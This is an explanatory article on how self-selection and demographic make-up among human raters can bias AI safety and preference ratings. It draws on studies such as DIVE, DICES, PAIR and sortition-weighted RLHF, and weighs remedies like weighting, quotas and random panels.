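Developers also pay raters to judge whether an answer is harmful, for example because it insults a group of people or describes violence in detail. They use these ratings to teach chatbots what to refuse, to train automatic filters and to check finished models. Self-selection is a bigger worry with these ratings than with ratings of helpfulness, because researchers have to warn people about disturbing content, and the people who mind it most can decline the task.

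### Declining a task because of what it contains

In the earlier landlord example, the ratings were biased only because heavy internet users were more likely to volunteer and also preferred the short answer. With disturbing content, a single reaction can both keep people from taking part and determine how they would have rated it.

Suppose a chatbot tells a joke about a murder, and 40% of white women over 55 would call it harmful. If these women are half as likely as the others to accept the task, the share of raters who call the joke harmful is

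(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1) = 25%

The quota is full, but the result is 15 points too low.

The real effect is probably weaker, because people can judge a joke harmful without being upset by it. If only half of the 40% would be upset, and only that half is reluctant to take part, 33% of raters would call the joke harmful. The effect could also go the other way, because people who have been harassed online may want to help make chatbots safer. If the 40% were one and a half times as likely as everyone else to take part, half of the raters would call the joke harmful.

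Reluctance to take part seems more likely, since a few dollars is a small reward for an unpleasant hour. But measuring it would require information about the people who declined, and the two main public datasets of safety ratings from diverse raters, DIVE and DICES, include only people who agreed to take part. Researchers can't ethically solve the problem by dropping the warnings.

### DIVE's conditions for taking part

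Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked people on Prolific to judge AI-generated images. Their dataset, DIVE, has 1,000 pairs of a user's request and the resulting image, with 450 chosen for bias, 300 for sexual content and 250 for violence. They set equal quotas for 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each, of whom 637 in total remained after quality checks.

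To fill one of these places, a person had to meet five conditions:

| Condition | Who it excludes |
|---|---|
| Has opted in to studies with content warnings and harmful content | People who prefer not to see such material |
| Has at least a technical or community college education | People who stopped at high school |
| Has an approval rate of at least 95% | Workers whose submissions were often rejected |
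| Is fluent in English | People who read it with difficulty |
| Lives in the United States or the United Kingdom | Everyone else |

The first condition selects people by something very close to the reaction that the study measures. The study paid well ($22.50 for an average of 37 minutes), but pay can't correct for this selection, because people who haven't opted in can't take part. The second condition excludes a group that made up 38% of the American public in Pew's sample. The retired bookkeeper could not have taken part if she left school at 18, even though the study had places for white women of her age.

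Those who got in went through a tutorial that described the kind of violent and explicit images they would see, so that they could decide whether to continue. The software then hid each image until the rater chose to view it, and raters could skip an image or quit the study. These measures are considerate, but each gives sensitive people another chance to drop out.

Few of the remaining raters seem to have skipped many images. They supplied 31,980 responses, or about 50 each, the number the researchers had assigned. One reason may be that sensitive people had already stayed away. Another may be that Rastogi and colleagues classed anyone with fewer than 45 annotations, out of about 55 including attention checks, as a low-quality rater. If skipped images didn't count as annotations, this rule would have removed careful people who skipped more than ten. The researchers also flagged people who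 chose "not harmful" more than 35 times for manual review, which could have removed lenient raters.

The ethnic quotas were broader than their names suggest. Prolific's categories didn't match the five groups, so the researchers filled the "East Asian" quota from the categories "Middle Eastern" and "East Asian", and the "South Asian" quota from "South Asian" and "Southeast Asian". An Iranian American and a Korean American could both count as East Asian. If raters from one category are stricter than those from the other, the quota's average depends on how many volunteered from each.

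### Who found the images harmful

DIVE's raters scored each image from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), first for themselves and then for how other people would see it.

| Raters | Harm to you | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latino | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
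| Aged 18–27 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Aged 28–43 | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Aged 44 and over | 0.96 | 1.27 |

Ratings differed most by ethnicity, then by gender, and hardly differed by age. A pool with too many white men would therefore be too lenient. But the groups' ratings overlapped a great deal. After adjusting for other demographic traits and the topic of the image, Rastogi and colleagues estimated a probability of 0.57 that a Black rater would give a higher score than a white rater, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The corresponding probability for women compared with men was 0.55.

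Asking raters to predict other people's reactions narrowed most of the gaps. The difference between Black and white raters fell from 0.43 points to 0.20, and the difference between women and men fell from 0.23 to 0.09. This kind of question may therefore reduce the effect of raters' own demographics, although their predictions may be inaccurate.

Safety decisions often rest on only three to five ratings, so the researchers simulated small panels. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and counted the images that one panel usually flagged and the other usually passed. Of the 450 bias images, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each usually flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else usually passed, so the group doing the rating changed the verdict on about one image in 17.

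Equal-sized groups are useful for comparisons like these, but they do not make the overall average representative. White raters made up about a fifth of DIVE. If they made up 60% of a sample and the other four groups 10% each, the average rating of harm to oneself would fall from 0.96 to 0.87. A developer who took DIVE's average as the view of the American public would therefore probably be too strict. This calculation does not account for differences between people who opted in and those who did not.

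### DICES and the lynching tree

The closest equivalent for chatbot conversations is DICES-350, one of two datasets collected at Google and described in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). In each of its 350 conversations, a person had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and 123 raters in the United States judged the chatbot's last reply. Every rater judged every conversation, so differences between groups can't come from having rated different conversations.

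Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. By this rule, raters called just over 60% of conversations safe and 33% unsafe, and were unsure about 6%.

In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of Black raters (16 of 23) called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of white raters (9 of 25). Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, and most of the other 349 presumably divided the groups less.

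The recruiters aimed for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. They then removed 19 people for low-quality work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Fourteen of the 19 were men, so an almost even split between the sexes became 57 women and 47 men. Only two of the remaining raters were white millennials, while 12 were Asian millennials (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023, *GRASP*).

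Prabhakaran and colleagues tested whether members of a group agree more with each other than with outsiders. Their index divides agreement inside the group by agreement with everyone else, and a value above 1 suggests a shared view. For white men it is

0.218 / 0.173 = 1.26

which was the highest value for any group in DICES-350. White men called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe, compared with about twice as often for all raters. For Asian women, the index was only 0.54, so they agreed with outsiders more than with each other. Age and gender made no significant difference on their own. But there were only nine white men and nine Asian women, and a few different volunteers could have changed either result.

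Homan and colleagues combined the two DICES datasets, which gave them 252 raters from the United States and India, and estimated the effect of each trait with the others held constant. Ethnicity alone made no clear difference to how often people called a conversation unsafe, but combinations of ethnicity and gender did. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were stricter than white raters of either sex. The paper is inconsistent about age. According to its text, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to a figure caption, "unsafe" ratings fall with age.

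More than three-quarters of these 252 raters had a college degree, although the researchers had balanced other traits carefully.

Quota matching works best when people within a cell think alike, but agreement within cells is low. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the group that agreed most in DICES-350, Latina women, scored 0.24. In DIVE, the highest score for any combination of age and ethnicity was 0.33, for Black raters aged 18 to 27. Some of this disagreement must come from carelessness or confusion, but people in the same cell also often judge the same content differently.

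Balanced groups can't show whether the Latina women who took part resemble those who didn't. DICES raters signed a consent form that warned of offensive content and could quit at any time. The raters were paid contractors, according to Homan and colleagues, so turning the work down may have been harder for them than for someone browsing Prolific. Some people who disliked the material might therefore have stayed, but the dataset has no ratings or demographic details from people who saw the warning and left.

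### Stricter experts in one dataset, laxer experts in the other

An expert in trust and safety also labelled every conversation in DICES-350, and a pool of five others checked the labels. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% (about 105 conversations), while the reverse happened in 4% (about 14).

The crowd was therefore much more lenient than the experts, even though a rater who answered "yes" to just one of 16 questions was counted as calling the conversation unsafe. Majority voting explains part of this. If 45% of raters call a conversation unsafe and 55% call it safe, the crowd's verdict is "safe", which doesn't show that nearly half the raters had concerns.

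DIVE suggests the opposite. Raters trained in safety policy had called only 24% of its images unsafe, and Rastogi and colleagues found that these raters missed many of the bias images that the diverse raters considered harmful. The comparison is less fair to the policy raters than it looks, because the researchers had deliberately chosen images that divided people. In 366 of the 1,000 cases, all five policy raters had said "safe" while the person who submitted the image had said "unsafe". The comparison also used the higher of each crowd rater's two harm scores.

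Neither result shows how the crowd compares with the public. Experts apply a company's written policy, which may forbid things that most people accept, such as endorsing a brand, and may allow stereotypes that many people resent. If the public is as lenient as the DICES crowd, the crowd is unbiased and the experts are stricter than the public. If volunteers are unusually hard to shock, the public is stricter than the crowd and may even be stricter than the experts.

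### First language, age and education

Quotas usually cover age but not education or first language. *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics* (Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh, 2020) reports that all three affected how crowdworkers labelled personal attacks in comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The crowdworkers had labelled about 116,000 comments, and 2,190 of these workers had given demographic details.

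The researchers compared two groups at a time, such as native and non-native speakers of English. They selected comments that at least six people from each group had labelled, then trained 20 classifiers on each group's labels. Since the comments were the same, any consistent difference between the two sets of classifiers had to come from the labels.

Classifiers trained by native speakers caught more attacks than those trained by non-native speakers. Classifiers trained by people with no more than a high school education also caught more attacks than those trained by more educated people. Classifiers trained by people over 30 scored better overall than those trained by younger people. Gender made no significant difference.

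The p-values for age and education, both below one in a million, overstate the strength of these results because the 20 classifiers for each group all learned from ratings of the same few thousand comments by overlapping sets of raters. Training 200 classifiers per group would have made the p-values even smaller without adding any raters.

The direction of the bias is easier to see in the labels. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen et al., 2021) compared how often different groups flagged the same comments in this project and in two related tasks.

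| Groups compared | Personal attack | Aggression | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native / non-native speakers | 20.0% / 14.4% | 23.2% / 16.1% | 16.9% / 11.8% |
| Over 30 / under 30 | 18.5% / 15.8% | 20.9% / 17.8% | 15.1% / 12.5% |
| No bachelor's degree / degree | 17.6% / 15.8% | 20.3% / 17.6% | 15.2% / 12.6% |
| Women / men | 18.7% / 16.0% | 21.4% / 17.7% | 16.4% / 12.1% |

Native speakers, older people, people without a degree and women were all stricter. But when Liu and colleagues tested individual raters' accuracy against the majority label, accuracy did not differ significantly by education. They divided people at the bachelor's degree, while Al Kuwatly and colleagues divided them at high school, which may explain why their results differ.

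We can use these figures to estimate how much the education gap biases ratings. The share of graduates was 23 percentage points higher in the matched Prolific sample that Tang and colleagues studied than in the public. If graduates flag 1.8 percentage points fewer comments as personal attacks than non-graduates do, the sample's rate is too low by 0.23 × 1.8, or about 0.4 points. For aggression and toxicity the error is about 0.6 points. This is a small bias towards leniency, provided that the graduates and non-graduates on Prolific are typical of their groups.

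A language filter biases ratings in the opposite direction. If a fifth of the population are non-native speakers and a developer admits only native speakers, the share of comments flagged as attacks rises by about one percentage point (0.2 × 5.6). Part of the gap between native and non-native speakers may have a cause other than language, since many non-native crowdworkers probably lived outside the English-speaking countries and knew less about what counts as an insult in those countries.

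### Attitudes to racism and free speech

Demographic traits may partly stand in for attitudes that researchers seldom measure. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (*Annotators with Attitudes*, 2021) asked 641 people on MTurk to rate how offensive and how racist 15 short posts were, then asked them about their beliefs. Five posts contained swearing, five were in African American English, and five were prejudiced against Black people, such as one asking why there is no white history month.

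For the prejudiced posts, beliefs were strongly linked to ratings of racism:

| Rater's attitude or identity | Correlation with rating the posts as racist |
|---|---|
| Holds racist beliefs | −0.57 |
| Believes hate speech does harm | 0.53 |
| Believes offensive speech should be free | −0.47 |
| Politically conservative | −0.44 |
| Altruistic | 0.44 |
| Empathetic | 0.29 |

Women also rated these posts as more racist than men did, by about a third of a standard deviation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, which was about 33% for racist beliefs and about 3% for gender. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts, although Black raters found them slightly more offensive (3.85 compared with 3.59 out of 5).

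A quota on gender and ethnicity would therefore have missed most of what distinguished strict raters from lenient ones in this study. In a second study by the same team, 173 people rated 571 posts. The links were weaker, but racist beliefs were still associated with lower ratings.

The direction of the bias depends on the content. Conservative raters were more lenient towards the prejudiced posts but stricter about African American English and swearing. The researchers recruited for racial and political diversity but still got 59% liberals and 29% conservatives. A pool like this would probably be too strict about racist posts and too lenient about swearing. Making all the ratings stricter or more lenient could not correct both errors, though Prolific's party quota might reduce them.

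These attitudes could also affect who accepts the task. People who believe that hate speech does harm rate it most severely, and they may well be less willing to read it for pay. Sap and colleagues' studies can't confirm this because everyone in them had agreed to take part.

Workers may not always report their own reaction either. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, found that workers often give the answer they think the client wants, to avoid losing pay. An approval requirement like DIVE's 95% may favour workers who are good at guessing what clients want. Their guesses could make the ratings stricter or more lenient, depending on the client.

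### Why demographics predict individuals so badly

Other studies suggest that demographic traits do little to predict how a particular person will rate. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trained models to predict how each of 5,002 people had labelled comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan as toxic or not. Each person had a separate layer, trained on about 22 of their own labels. The researchers then added layers shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they also assigned people to these groups at random.

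Adding layers for the true groups did not significantly improve the models' scores for any trait. For women, the models scored 62.2 out of 100 without group layers, 62.3 with layers for the true genders and 62.4 with layers for random ones.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with large language models. Training the models on raters' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve their predictions, while training them on individuals' own ratings helped by a relatively large margin.

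These results are compatible with the group differences found on Wikipedia, where people without a degree flagged 17.6% of comments as personal attacks and graduates flagged 15.8%. Knowing someone's group hardly helps to predict a single label, because "not an attack" is the better guess for most comments whichever group they belong to. But the average share of comments flagged still falls if a pool has too many graduates. The "ecological fallacy" in the first paper's title is the mistake of assuming that an individual must behave like the average of their group.

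Demographics were also less likely to improve predictions in the first study because its models had already learned from each person's own labels, which probably reflect some of the influence of age or education. Demographics might help more with people whose earlier ratings are unknown. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that group traits may matter more when the comments are about those groups, as in the posts that Sap's team used.

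If demographics explain little of the variation in ratings, a quota on them can't achieve much, but it can still matter who does the rating. Suppose the quota traits explain 3% of the variation. The standard deviation within cells is then √0.97, or 98.5%, of what it is in the whole population. In Meng's identity, the error is proportional to this standard deviation, so nearly as much error remains possible within the cells as in a sample with no quotas.

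The remaining 97% would not bias ratings if it were unrelated to whether people take part. Neither study tested this, because both used only ratings from people who had agreed to take part. Their results are a good reason to expect less from demographic quotas, but they don't show whether volunteers resemble other people, or whether any bias is lenient or strict.

### Lenient or strict?

The likely direction depends on how the pool differs from the public and on what it is rating.

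| How the pool differs from the public | Likely bias | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too many white people or men | Lenient, especially on bias in images | Fairly good, and quotas can correct it |
| Too many graduates | Slightly lenient | Moderate, from one family of Wikipedia datasets |
| Too few older people | Lenient on personal attacks | Weak, since DIVE found almost no effect of age |
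| Only native speakers of English | Strict | Moderate, but country may explain part of it |
| Too many liberals | Strict on racist posts, lenient on swearing | Fairly good for the United States |
| Only people willing to see harmful content | Probably lenient | No direct measurement |

The last row could matter more than the others. Suppose, as a guess, that people who opt in to harmful content score half a standard deviation lower than the public on believing that hate speech does harm. Given the correlation of 0.53 in Sap's study, we would expect their ratings of racist posts to be about a quarter of a standard deviation more lenient. Assuming that ratings follow a bell curve, if half of the public would call a post racist, only about 40% of these raters would. That error of about 10 percentage points compares with about half a point from the surplus of graduates.

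Instead of guessing, researchers could ask about these beliefs in an ordinary survey, before any mention of harmful content, and later invite the same people to a safety task with the usual warning. They could then compare the beliefs of those who accepted and those who declined, without showing anyone disturbing material against their will.

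## Can weighting or better recruitment remove the bias?

Developers can correct for self-selection by giving some raters more weight than others, or they can recruit different people. Weighting works only if the raters in each group resemble the people they stand in for. In a large Pew test on ordinary survey questions, the best weighting removed about 30% of the error in opt-in samples. In a later Pew study, randomly recruited samples had less than half the error of opt-in samples, but neither PRISM nor Community Alignment recruited raters randomly.

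### Copying the labels of under-represented raters

Correcting a pool is worthwhile only if its make-up affects the model that learns from it. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested this with simulated raters. They also tested a simple correction, PAIR (Population-Aligned Instance Replication), which has four steps:

1. Sort the raters into groups, and find each group's share of the population (P) and of the pool (S).
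2. Give each group the weight P / S.
3. Multiply all the weights by the same constant, so that they come close to whole numbers.
4. Round the weights, and include each group's labels in the training data that many times.

In their main example, nine people label each tweet as offensive or not. Six are type A, who rarely call a tweet offensive, and three are type B, who do so more often. The population is half A and half B, so type A's weight is 0.5 / (6/9) = 0.75 and type B's is 0.5 / (3/9) = 1.5. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2. The developer therefore keeps the type A labels as they are and doubles the type B labels, which makes six of each.

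Eckman and colleagues based the simulation on 3,000 real tweets. For each tweet, they calculated what share of 12 real labels were "offensive". They then lowered that share by a fixed amount to get type A's chance of saying "offensive", and raised it by the same amount for type B. The amount ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. If half the population would call a tweet offensive, a 30-point shift gives a type A rater a 20% chance of calling it offensive and a type B rater an 80% chance.

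| Training data | Type A labels | Type B labels | Expected share saying "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced pool | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Unbalanced pool | 6 | 3 | 40% |
| More unbalanced pool | 9 | 3 | 35% |
| Unbalanced pool after PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice | 50% |

The team trained a small language model on each version and tested it on 500 other tweets. Unbalanced pools harmed the model's calibration, which is the match between the predicted and actual share of people who called a tweet offensive. The harm grew as the two types differed more. After PAIR, the model was about as well calibrated as one trained on the balanced pool.

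But the models' F1 scores barely differed. F1 measures yes-or-no verdicts, combining the share of the model's "offensive" verdicts that are right with the share of offensive tweets it catches. If 80% of people would call a tweet offensive and the model predicts 70%, its verdict still counts as correct. A developer who checked only F1 could therefore conclude that the pool's make-up doesn't matter, but it would matter for a reward model, which learns from the size of the majority as well as from which answer the majority preferred.

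For hate speech, PAIR improved neither calibration nor F1 across all tweets. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the design of their simulation and the rarity of the label, which the original raters had applied only about 17% of the time.

The simulation's design may explain much of this result. Suppose 5% of the original raters called a tweet hateful, and the simulation makes type A raters 20 points less likely to do so and type B raters 20 points more likely. Type A's chance can't go below zero, so it is 0%, while type B's is 25%. The correct share for the simulated population is therefore 12.5%, but the test still compares the model with the original 5%. An unbalanced pool gives 8.3%, which scores better because it is closer to 5%. This problem disappears for ambiguous tweets, which 40% to 60% of the original raters had called hateful, and PAIR did seem to help on those.

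A more serious limitation is that all raters of the same type behaved alike. The three type B raters could therefore represent the three missing ones perfectly, so the simulation guaranteed the condition that weighting depends on. The results show that an unbalanced pool can distort a trained model and that weighting can correct the distortion under ideal conditions, but not how close real raters come to those conditions.

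### What extra copies cannot supply

Applied to the matched Prolific sample that Tang and colleagues studied, PAIR would give these weights for education:

| Education | Pool | Public | Weight | Times used, if rounded directly | Times used, if doubled first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 13% | 38% | 2.9 | 3 | 6 |
| Some college | 34% | 31% | 0.9 | 1 | 2 |
| College graduate | 53% | 30% | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

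Rounding the weights directly would leave graduates with 42% of the labels. Doubling the weights before rounding would reduce that to 27%, much closer to graduates' 30% share of the public. A developer can also train with the unrounded weights.

Weighting makes a result less precise because counting some raters' answers more heavily adds no new opinions. By the effective sample size formula used earlier, 800 raters with these weights would be about as informative as 500 with equal weights.

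A bigger problem is that the 13% who left school early may differ from the 38% they represent, as their answers to Tang's knowledge questions suggested. Counting each of them three times also triples the influence of whatever makes them unusual. In the same study, Tang and colleagues found that weighting by age, sex, education and race did not significantly improve either Prolific sample.

Weighting on a more relevant trait could remove more of the bias. In the earlier example of women over 55, a surplus of heavy internet users among the raters raised support for answer A from 55% to 67%. Weighting by internet use would count each light user nine times as much as each heavy user and bring the result back to 55%.

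That assumes the light users who volunteered are typical. If 55% of them preferred answer A, compared with 40% of all light users, the weighted result would be 62.5%. Weighting would reduce the error from 13.5 points to 7.5.

When developers set weights, they also have to account for how many ratings each group provides. Suppose people over 55 are 30% of the population and 20% of the raters, but provide only 5% of the ratings. A weight based on the number of raters (30 / 20 = 1.5) would raise their weighted share of the ratings to only about 8%.

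### Choosing traits to weight on

Pew's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) tested how much the choice of traits matters. It used more than 30,000 interviews from three opt-in vendors, all of which had filled the same demographic quotas. It compared the answers with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government and academic surveys, on subjects such as voting, health insurance and tablet use.

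They tried three weighting methods, separately and in combination:

- **Raking** adjusts the weights for one trait at a time and repeats until all the traits fit. Suppose 60% of a sample are women and 60% are graduates, and the targets are 50% and 30%. Correcting the share of women and then the share of graduates might leave 51.3% women, so the procedure corrects for sex again, then education, until both are right.
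- **Matching** starts with a set of people who represent the population, finds the most similar survey respondent for each, and discards the rest.
- **Propensity weighting** estimates how likely each kind of person is to be in the survey, and gives more weight to people who were unlikely to be there.

The method made little difference. Raking, the simplest, came within 0.3 points of the best procedure. The choice of traits mattered more:

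| Average error, in percentage points | All 24 benchmarks | Political engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas only | 8.4 | 22.3 |
| Weighted on age, sex, race, education and region | 7.6 | 19.4 |
| Also weighted on party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity | 6.0 at best | 10.6 |

Weighting on the political traits worked best on political questions, presumably because voter registration is closely related to voting. Weighting on demographics alone did little, much as Redmiles and colleagues found for internet use.

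Mercer and colleagues also found that a larger sample doesn't remove the bias. When they used raking with the full set of traits, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people reduced the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average bias stayed at 6.3.

Weighting made the results on personal finances worse. Like MTurk workers, the respondents had more education than the public but lower incomes, so correcting the education gap made the sample even poorer. A developer who weights on education should therefore weight on income too.

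The results suggest weighting AI ratings on traits closely related to the judgement, such as chatbot use, internet skill or beliefs about whether hate speech does harm. The study didn't test this, because technology use was one of the outcomes it estimated. An earlier Pew comparison of nine opt-in samples, which Mercer and colleagues describe, offers slight support. The most accurate sample's weights included how often people went online, but they also included political traits, and the vendor used a more complex method, so internet use may not explain the accuracy.

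The census doesn't count chatbot users, so a developer would need population figures from another good, recent survey. The share of American adults who had used ChatGPT nearly doubled between mid-2023 and early 2025, so weighting a 2025 pool to the 2023 figure would give far too much influence to people who had never tried it. Raters would also have to report their own chatbot use truthfully, even if they suspect that claiming some experience gets them more work.

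### A citizens' assembly of raters

Organisers of citizens' assemblies have a similar problem, because the people who volunteer seldom resemble the country's population. Many use sortition (selection by lot) with quotas to keep the group balanced. Sana, Wu and Wells applied this method to preference data in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (February 2026).

The researchers started with the 1,394 raters in PRISM who had provided usable comparisons. They set American quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and let each group's share differ from its target by up to 10% of that target. The largest panel that met all the quotas had 145 people. An algorithm then designed a lottery among the possible panels that maximized the lowest chance of selection among the raters, then the next lowest, and so on.

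The team used the lottery in two ways. A "hard panel" is one group of 145 drawn by lot, and only its members' ratings go into training. A "soft panel" keeps everyone but weights each rater by their chance of selection. With a single quota trait, the soft panel gives raters the same relative weights as PAIR does. Suppose 80 of 100 raters are graduates and a panel of ten needs three graduates and seven others. Each graduate has a 3/80 (3.75%) chance of selection, and each of the others has a 7/20 (35%) chance. PAIR's weights would be 0.375 and 3.5, both ten times as large.

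Sana and colleagues trained versions of Llama, Meta's open model, on each set of ratings. They compared these versions against 75 principles from a "public constitution" that about 1,000 Americans helped write for Anthropic. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the versions' answers by how well each answer followed the principle.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average uses of each comparison |
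|---|---|---|---|
| All of PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |
| PRISM's census-balanced American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 |
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 |

The table lists the versions from worst to best, and the order was the same for all three sizes of Llama. With the largest, the hard panel's answers beat those of the version trained on all of PRISM 61.8% of the time. The soft panel's answers beat them only 52.0% of the time, which is distinguishable from 50%, but the advantage is very small.

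The large gap between the two panels' gains is suspicious. Sana and colleagues prove that, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, training on a hard panel has the same objective as training on the soft panel. Both have the same target demographic mix, so the mix alone can't explain the gap.

Repetition might, since the smaller datasets were repeated many more times to give all versions the same number of training steps (last column).

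Sana and colleagues checked for this by stopping the two smaller versions early, once their parameters had changed about as much as those of the others. The order stayed the same, but the version trained on the hard panel had still gone through each comparison about 12 times, and the one trained on the American sample about 7 times. The paper has no version trained on ratings from 145 raters drawn without quotas, which would have separated the effect of a small dataset from that of a balanced one.

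The panel versions also gave each rater the same total influence (before the soft panel's weights), however many comparisons they had made. Sana and colleagues describe no such step for the other versions, so part of the gain may come from limiting the busiest raters. They also drew only one hard panel, and their confidence intervals reflect variation between rankings, not how much the result would change with a different panel of 145 people.

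Only 56 of the 145 raters lived in the United States, while 27 lived in the United Kingdom and the rest elsewhere, so people from other countries filled many of the places meant for Americans. A married Catholic graduate in Manchester could fill a place meant for one in Ohio. Yet the hard panel beat the all-American sample 57.6% of the time on principles written by Americans. Either its balance on religion, education and other traits mattered more than nationality, or something other than representativeness produced the gain.

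### Who wrote the public constitution

The benchmark has selection problems too. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults through the survey company PureSpectrum to match the country on age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't match on race because they depended on the company's demographic tools, and they don't list education among the matched traits.

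Participants also had to know something about AI. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) lists the two screening questions, which asked what people had discussed with friends or family in the past month and what news they had read about in the past four months. Only people who chose "Generative AI/Chat GPT" both times could take part. If the form allowed only one answer to each question, it also excluded people who had discussed AI but chose another topic, such as the economy.

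The organisers used the screen because people in unscreened trials were confused and submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that it would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of a product have never discussed it at home, so the share who could pass both questions was probably much lower.

The constitution is a weaker test of selection bias because most PRISM raters had used language models, and everyone who worked on the constitution had read about and discussed AI. If people with no interest in AI want chatbots to behave differently, neither group's views would reflect that, and a model could score well just because the two self-selected groups resemble each other.

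The way the organisers chose the principles also removed most disagreements. Participants voted on each other's proposals, and software sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions. The organisers scored each proposal by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it, and kept proposals that scored above about 0.72. A proposal supported by 95% of one group and 50% of the other would score 0.475 and fail. Proposals to put the common good before individual rights failed, and so did proposals to do the reverse. The surviving principles are therefore the ones for which the choice of raters matters least.

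Some principles are also vague. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes principles that favour the response that is "more convenient", "least scary" or "most acceptable". GPT-5.2 had to interpret these terms. Its five rankings of each set of answers were usually consistent, but they may not match the American public's views, because nobody asked the public which answers it found most acceptable.

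### How much more accurate are random samples?

Pew has also compared opt-in samples with randomly recruited panels. In *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, Mercer and Lau (2023) gave the same questionnaire to three samples of each kind, each with about 5,000 adults. The opt-in samples had quotas for age by gender, race and ethnicity, and education. The researchers weighted all six samples the same way and compared the results with government data.

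| | Random panels | Opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all adults | 2.6 points | 5.8 points |
| Average error, ages 18 to 29 | 3.6 points | 11.2 points |
| Average error, Hispanic adults | 3.6 points | 10.8 points |
| Said "yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions | 1–2% | 8% |

Random recruitment didn't remove selection bias. All three randomly recruited panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, probably because people who care about politics are more willing to join a panel. The opt-in samples' estimates were within 3 points of actual turnout.

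The last row suggests that much of the opt-in samples' error came from careless or dishonest answers. If 8% of respondents say "yes" to everything, a benefit that 1% of people receive will seem to reach 9%. Weighting and quotas can't correct this, because these respondents may be lying about their age and ethnicity too. The gap in the table may also overstate the error on Prolific, where Tang's team found very few careless answers.

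Pew runs one of the random panels and designed the weighting for it, which may have favoured that kind of sample. But MacInnis and Krosnick (2019), in *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples*, found much the same in surveys from 2012, using a measure of error that penalises large misses more heavily. After weighting, the error was 4.9 points for a random internet panel, 6.0 and 6.3 for two panels that mixed random recruits with volunteers, and between 6.4 and 9.4 for six opt-in samples. Across the mixed and opt-in samples, weighting improved accuracy in 73% of comparisons and reduced it in 27%.

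*Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (Enns and Marshall, 2026) argues that the survey industry should stop treating random recruitment as a sign of accuracy. Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, a survey firm that sells both random and non-random samples. The turnout error partly supports their argument, because it shows that a random panel can be badly wrong on a particular question, but random panels are still much more accurate on average.

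A developer could have a random panel rate only a few hundred randomly chosen pairs that the usual raters had also judged. If 61% of the usual raters and 54% of the panel preferred the shorter answers in those pairs, the developer could subtract 7 points from the usual raters' figure for short answers in the rest of the data. This requires the gap to be about the same in the other pairs. It also requires honest answers, an assumption that *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) identifies in most methods for combining random and nonrandom samples.

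### What each remedy assumes

| Remedy | What has to be true | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| More quota traits | Volunteers in each smaller group are typical of it | Differences on traits without a quota |
| Weighting on technology use or attitudes | The same, and good population figures exist | People with no chance of joining |
| A random panel as a reference | People who refuse would rate like those who join | Gaps that vary between kinds of answer |
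| More pay for reluctant people | Money persuades them more than it attracts keen people | People who refuse at any price |
| Limits per rater | The busiest raters differ from the others | Differences between raters and the public |

Extra quotas soon become hard to fill. Prolific's standard sample has 50 cells, each a combination of traits, and adding three levels of education and two of internet use would make 300. A sample of 300 people would then average one person per cell. Sana and colleagues avoided this by setting a separate quota for each trait instead of each combination, but could still use only about a tenth of PRISM's raters at a time.

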